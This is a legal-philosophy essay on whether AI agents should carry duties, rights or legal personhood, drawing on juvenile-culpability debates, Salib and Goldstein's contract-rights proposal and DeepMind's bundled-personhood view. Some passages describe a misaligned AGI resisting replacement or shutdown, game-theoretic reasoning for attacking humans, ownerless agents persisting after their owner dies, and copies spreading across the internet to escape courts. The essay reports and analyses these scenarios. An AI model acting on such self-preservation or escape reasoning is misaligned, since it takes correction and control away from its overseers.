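The adult-activities exception also supports holding AI agents to the adult standard of care. Companies want agents to drive, give medical advice and trade securities, which adults need a license to do for others. If courts looked at danger instead of licensing, as the Washington judges did with the snowmobile, the exception would also cover an agent that runs commands on other people's servers, which requires no license. Agents that sort holiday photographs would fall outside the exception, but they rarely do enough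 harm for the standard to matter.

Justice Loevinger's argument about notice allows some leniency. A server's owner gets no warning that an experimental agent will probe it, but someone who agrees to try a chatbot clearly marked as experimental can check its answers. A lower standard might be fair toward that user, as long as it did not apply to strangers.

English judges have not lowered the standard of care for drivers just because they are inexperienced. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, partly because she was insured. This was hard on her, because people need practice to become good drivers and make mistakes while they learn. That objection has little force for AI agents, because the company pays the damages and can delay deploying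 an agent until the agent performs well enough.

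## Pairing degrees of responsibility with degrees of rights

If a company always pays for the harm its agent carelessly causes, the agent needs neither duties nor rights of its own. Some writers would give it both, and increase them together as its abilities grow. This pairing appeals partly because duties without rights amount to servitude, as Kurki's example of American slaves shows. But rights without duties are common, as with a newborn, who has a right not to be injured but has no duties to anyone.

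### Protections and powers

*Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017) uses a standard legal division of rights into four kinds. A claim lets its holder demand something from someone, and a privilege leaves the holder free to act. A power lets the holder change a legal situation, for instance by signing a contract. An immunity protects the holder from other people's powers.

Claims and immunities are mostly protective and rest on interests. A baby has them because people can hurt her. Powers require competence, because someone who uses them badly can hurt himself or others. Ownership includes both kinds of rights. A six-year-old can inherit a house because she has as much interest in a home as an adult does, but an adult has to manage it until she can judge whether to sell it.

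Different powers also call for different abilities. Morse (2020) points out in *Against the Received Wisdom* that a person who signs a contract must understand what it means and does. To make a valid will, a person must know what he owns and who would naturally inherit it, and be able to form a coherent plan from this. Courts usually apply such tests person by person, but minors can nearly always back out of a contract, however capable they are.

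Using a power brings a duty with it. Laukyte gives the example of contracts, where the right to make one should come with a duty to perform it. Minors don't have that duty. The law lets them back out of contracts to protect them from bad bargains, so few sellers will give a sixteen-year-old credit.

Elsewhere, rights and duties often change independently. A woman with advanced dementia loses the power to sign contracts, and no court would punish her, but she keeps every protection against injury and probably needs more of them. A young defendant's right to a fair trial also doesn't shrink with his blame, as *Gault* established when it rejected the exchange of children's rights for promised care. A fourteen-year-old must obey the law against robbery although he can't vote for the people who make it. The usual explanation is that a boy can understand robbery well before he can judge a party's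 economic policy. One philosopher thinks his lack of a vote matters much more than this explanation suggests.

### Yaffe's argument from the vote

In *The Age of Culpability* (2018), Yale professor Gideon Yaffe argues that courts should be lenient toward children who commit crimes because children have little say over the law. He wants a reason that covers every offender under eighteen, including Christopher Simmons, the killer in *Roper*. Immaturity isn't such a reason, because some seventeen-year-olds are as mature as adults. He adds that if girls mature earlier than boys, courts applying a rule based on maturity could punish a sixteen-year-old girl as an adult and spare a boy of the same age, which he finds intolerable.

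The argument has four steps.

1. A person is criminally culpable to the extent that his act shows a failure to recognize, weigh or respond to the legal reasons against it.
2. Those legal reasons are weaker for someone who has less say over the law.
3. People under eighteen have less say than adults, mainly because they can't vote.
4. The same crime therefore shows a smaller failure in a seventeen-year-old than in an adult, and he deserves less punishment.

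Suppose, with invented weights, that the law gives an adult a reason of strength 10 not to rob a store and gives a seventeen-year-old boy a reason of strength 7. Each treats his reason as if it had a strength of 2. The adult has undervalued his reason by 8 and the boy by 5, even if their minds work in the same way.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Yaffe supports it with an imaginary tiddlywinks club whose members choose how much to pay in dues, up to $100, and get a proportional say over the rules. If a member breaks the rule about wearing a bow tie, the club can tell him that it is his rule too, but this is less convincing if he paid very little. The club might answer that he accepted all the rules when he joined, whatever he paid. Yaffe agrees that some clubs work that way, but thinks the criminal law of a democracy gets part of its authority from citizens' say over it.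 In the Irish Times interview *Would lowering voting age justify being tougher on under 18s?*, he compares punishing a child in full with drafting people into the army of a government they have no say over.

Yaffe opposes the obvious response of letting children vote and then punishing them as adults. Parents control what their children read and whom they meet, so they would gain more political influence than people without children. But he accepts that a country that lowers its voting age to sixteen must hold sixteen-year-olds fully responsible for their crimes. Austria has let sixteen-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007 and still applies juvenile law to them. Yaffe could say that Austria is making a mistake, but its leniency toward sixteen-year-olds doesn't depend on their being unable to vote.

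### Murder, foreigners and felons

Simmons is a hard case for Yaffe. In his review of *The Age of Culpability*, Husak objects that the overwhelming reason not to throw a woman off a bridge is a moral one, which is as strong for a boy without a vote as for an adult. Yaffe replies that a state punishes people for breaking its laws, not for immorality as such. He argues that the state could not justly punish a man for something terrible he did before any law prohibited it, so only his legal reasons count. Husak is unsure that such a man would have a moral complaint about being punished, and adds that even if he would, a law against murder may just recognize a reason that people already had. Husak seems right about murder, which is the crime Simmons committed. Yaffe's view is more plausible for an offense such as breaking a curfew, which is wrong only because the law prohibits it.

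Foreigners can't vote either, yet few people think a tourist who commits a robbery deserves a shorter sentence for that reason. Yaffe (2020), in *Legal Reasons, Legal Desert, Legal Culpability*, answers that visitors and immigrants are not in a position to make what would otherwise be a valid complaint, because they agreed to the country's laws by choosing to enter it.

Brink (2019), in *The Moral Asymmetry of Juvenile and Adult Offenders*, replies that a visitor may not agree to every law. He argues that if the state can declare that entering the country counts as consent, it can also declare that a juvenile consents to adult penalties by committing a crime. This is a little unfair, because a tourist could have stayed at home, whereas a child doesn't choose where to be born. But consent is a poor answer for a woman whose parents brought her to the country when she was two and who is still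 not a citizen at forty.

According to Brink, Yaffe is willing to treat felons who have lost the vote somewhat like juveniles. In a state that takes the vote away after a conviction, that could make a man less culpable for his second robbery than for his first. Yaffe also told The Irish Times that a homeless person who has really lost the chance to influence the law deserves leniency, but added that even people with money have little individual influence. This weakens his case, because if one adult's vote counts for so little, the lack of it can hardly explain a large reduction in a boy's sentence. Yaffe could answer that being entitled to a say matters, however small the say, but then it is hard to see why lacking that entitlement should take years off a sentence.

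### Brink's argument from competence

Brink returns to the usual explanation, that most young offenders deserve less punishment because they are less responsible. Responsibility requires what Brink calls normative competence, the ability to recognize moral and legal rules and act on them. It also requires a situation that gives the person a fair chance to obey, which someone with a gun to his head does not have.

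In Brink's formula, deserved punishment is proportional to *W* × *R*, where *W* is the seriousness of the wrong and *R* is the offender's responsibility. If a robbery has a *W* of 10 and a sixteen-year-old has six-tenths of an adult's responsibility, he deserves 6 where the adult deserves 10. Brink objects that Yaffe's argument in effect lowers *W*, since it implies that the boy has less reason than an adult not to rob the store. Lowering *W* seems wrong, since the robbery wrongs the clerk as much as it would if an adult committed it.

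Because competence varies, Brink would make leniency for people under eighteen a presumption that a judge could set aside for a sufficiently mature sixteen- or seventeen-year-old. Brink also doubts that seventeen-year-olds should receive leniency for murder or torture, because it takes little moral skill to see that these are wrong. But on Brink's own account, seeing that an act is wrong is only half of competence.

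Yaffe's rule is much easier to apply, since a court needs to know only the defendant's age. Brink's requires a judgment of maturity that psychologists can't make reliably, and Brink admits that this is a practical reason to keep a fixed age. Still, Brink's account fits the law as a whole better. As Morse notes, minors' lack of experience and judgment also explains why they can cancel contracts, and nobody thinks the reason is that they had no say over contract law.

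### A capable agent without a vote

Yaffe and Brink wrote about children, but their arguments lead to opposite results for an AI agent that reasons and restrains itself as well as a careful adult. On Brink's account, the agent would be fully to blame for a crime unless its situation left it no fair chance to refuse. An operator's threat to erase it might count as duress. Current agents would often fail Brink's test of competence because their conduct only loosely follows their moral judgments.

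On Yaffe's account, the capable agent would deserve leniency because it has no say over the law. Its claim to leniency would be even stronger than a child's, since children have some right to political speech. It could not have agreed to the law by choosing to enter the country, because somebody else deployed it. Morse asks whether a person with no say over the law would be culpable at all. If so, something besides the vote must explain culpability, and Morse thinks it is capacity.

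Giving the agent a vote would be a bad remedy, because a company could make a million copies of it before an election. Yaffe's worry about parents' influence also applies more strongly here, since a developer can shape an agent's values far more thoroughly than a parent can shape a child's. The agent would therefore stay without a vote and stay less culpable, however wise it became, whereas a child's reduced culpability ends at eighteen.

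Brink's account is the more sensible guide to blame, but Yaffe's argument raises a fair question about authority. Brink agrees that the lack of a vote might weaken a state's right to punish juveniles as it punishes adults. Neither argument is a reason for the agent's victims to accept less compensation.

### Contracts as a route to safety

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend rights for AI systems on grounds of human safety rather than blame or maturity. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. Nobody can yet ensure that such a system will have the goals its makers want. Under present law, it would be a company's property. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40 percent, the company would gain by replacing it with a system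 whose goals overlapped by 80 percent. The first system would have reason to resist, because it couldn't achieve its goals once the company had shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking although both would prefer peace. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1 each.

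Now suppose AI systems can make enforceable contracts. People might offer computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, and both sides would gain. If future trade adds 5 to each side's payoff as long as both stay peaceful, peace is worth 8 and a surprise attack is still worth 4. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace is not guaranteed. But each side should stay peaceful if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the other will. If trade added only 1.5, each side would need to see more than about a 67 percent chance.

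Salib and Goldstein would add the right to own property, so that an AI system can keep what it earns, and the right to sue for wrongs done to it. Corporations already have all three rights. Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler ideas. Threatening AGI with punishment would add little, since it already expects its owner to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would not work by itself, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful, and because it would benefit AI at people's expense.

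The argument depends on the gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein expect human labor to keep some value for longer than many people think, because even an AI that does every job better than people may gain by specializing in what it does best and leaving some jobs to them. This is standard economics, but it does not explain why a much stronger party would trade for land and power stations that it could easily take. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not remove the danger.

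Parents give a teenager more freedom once he has shown that they can trust him. Salib and Goldstein would instead give contract and property rights to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, because those are the systems with which we need to keep the peace. Property rights would still help hold these systems responsible, since a court can collect a fine from a system only if it owns something.

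### Personhood in pieces

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind reject a single scale. Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle of separable rights and responsibilities, which a society can assign as practical problems require. On this view, an AI system could face penalties without having a vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

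They give two legal examples. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. The ship has something like a duty to pay, but few if any rights. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognizing it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it. This arrangement emphasizes what people owe the river.

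The ship is the better model for an AI agent that does harm. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then injures someone, there may be nobody to sue. They suggest a court could seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

This works only if the agent has some capital, so a law could require every such agent to keep a fund to pay claims. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a compensation fund for harm done by robots and raised the idea of making the most autonomous ones "electronic persons". By 2020 it had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

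Copying makes it even harder to hold an agent liable. Anyone with an agent's weights can start a new copy while the old one is in court, whereas a ship under arrest can't carry cargo elsewhere under another name. Shutting down one copy may not deter the agent if other copies will keep pursuing its goal. Leibo and colleagues want each agent to have a stable identity, through registration or cryptography, so that courts can identify it. Courts or legislatures would also have to decide whether a judgment against one copy binds the rest.

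Copies of an agent are also likely to make the same mistakes. A $1 million fund could easily cover one agent's $50,000 error, but if 1,000 copies made that error on the same day, the damage would be $50 million and the fund could pay victims only 2% of their losses. The fund should therefore grow with the number of copies, and whoever released them should pay any shortfall.

### The case against personhood

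That last condition answers much of the worry that companies would use their agents to avoid responsibility. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes law professor Lynn LoPucki's warning that algorithms with their own companies would help people evade responsibility. It proposes placing each AI system in an operating company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company that humans control and that is ultimately liable. The scheme protects victims only if the holding company must pay and has enough money to do so.

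Pope Leo XIV raised a broader objection on October 30, 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). If the agent in the Medicare breach had been a legal person with its own fund, OpenAI could have said that the agent was the wrongdoer and that the fund would pay. A rule that the agent's liability never reduces the company's would prevent this in court, but it would not stop the public from blaming the machine. The Pope's objection is weaker for an ownerless agent, because there may be no responsible human.

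According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, other critics, including Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, have argued that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. The article answers that a state can already dissolve a corporation, so an AI system with a corporation's status poses no new problem. If a future system had a human's legal status, pausing it and saving its weights and current state would resemble quarantine or detention before trial, which the law allows if somebody reviews it. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. This seems right as law, provided that officials can act first and hold the hearing afterward, since a system that is copying itself across the internet could keep spreading before a court hears the case.

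### Three agents compared

The table extends these views to three invented agents. A booking assistant, controlled by an airline, reserves flights for the airline's customers. An ownerless trader has little moral judgment and, years after its owner's death, still buys and sells online to pay for its servers. An adult-level agent reasons and restrains itself like a careful adult, has some goals its developer did not intend, and may be able to suffer.

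| Agent | View | Duties | Protections | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking assistant | All of them | None; the airline answers | None | None |
| Ownerless trader | Leibo and colleagues | Pay for harm from its capital | Perhaps a chance to answer claims | Hold money and make contracts |
| Ownerless trader | The other views | None; officials trace its makers or shut it down | None | None |
| Adult-level agent | Yaffe | Obey the criminal law | Lighter punishment | No vote |
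| Adult-level agent | Brink | Obey the criminal law | No discount for immaturity | None ruled out by incompetence |
| Adult-level agent | Salib and Goldstein | Keep its contracts, and perhaps obey other laws | Sue for wrongs done to it | Own property and make contracts |
| Adult-level agent | Leibo and colleagues | Those that solve a practical problem | Those that society finds useful | Perhaps contracts, without a vote |
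| Adult-level agent | *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* | Submit to suspension if dangerous | Continued existence, subject to review | Left open |
| Adult-level agent | The Pope and other opponents | None; humans answer | None | None |

Most agents in use today resemble the booking assistant, and the law can make the airline pay without a theory of personhood. The ownerless trader is the strongest case for giving agents a limited legal status, but there would be few such agents if the law banned releasing an agent without a responsible owner and a fund.

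The writers disagree about the adult-level agent because they want different things from the law. Yaffe and Brink ask what punishment an offender deserves, while Salib and Goldstein want to prevent a war between humans and AIs. A legislature could accept Brink's view of blame and still grant AI agents contract rights for the sake of peace, or it could deny those rights because it found the Pope more persuasive.

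If an agent can suffer, it has an interest in not being hurt, and its intelligence and self-restraint do not make that interest stronger. A booking assistant that could suffer would have the same kind of claim to protection as a newborn, with no duties in return.
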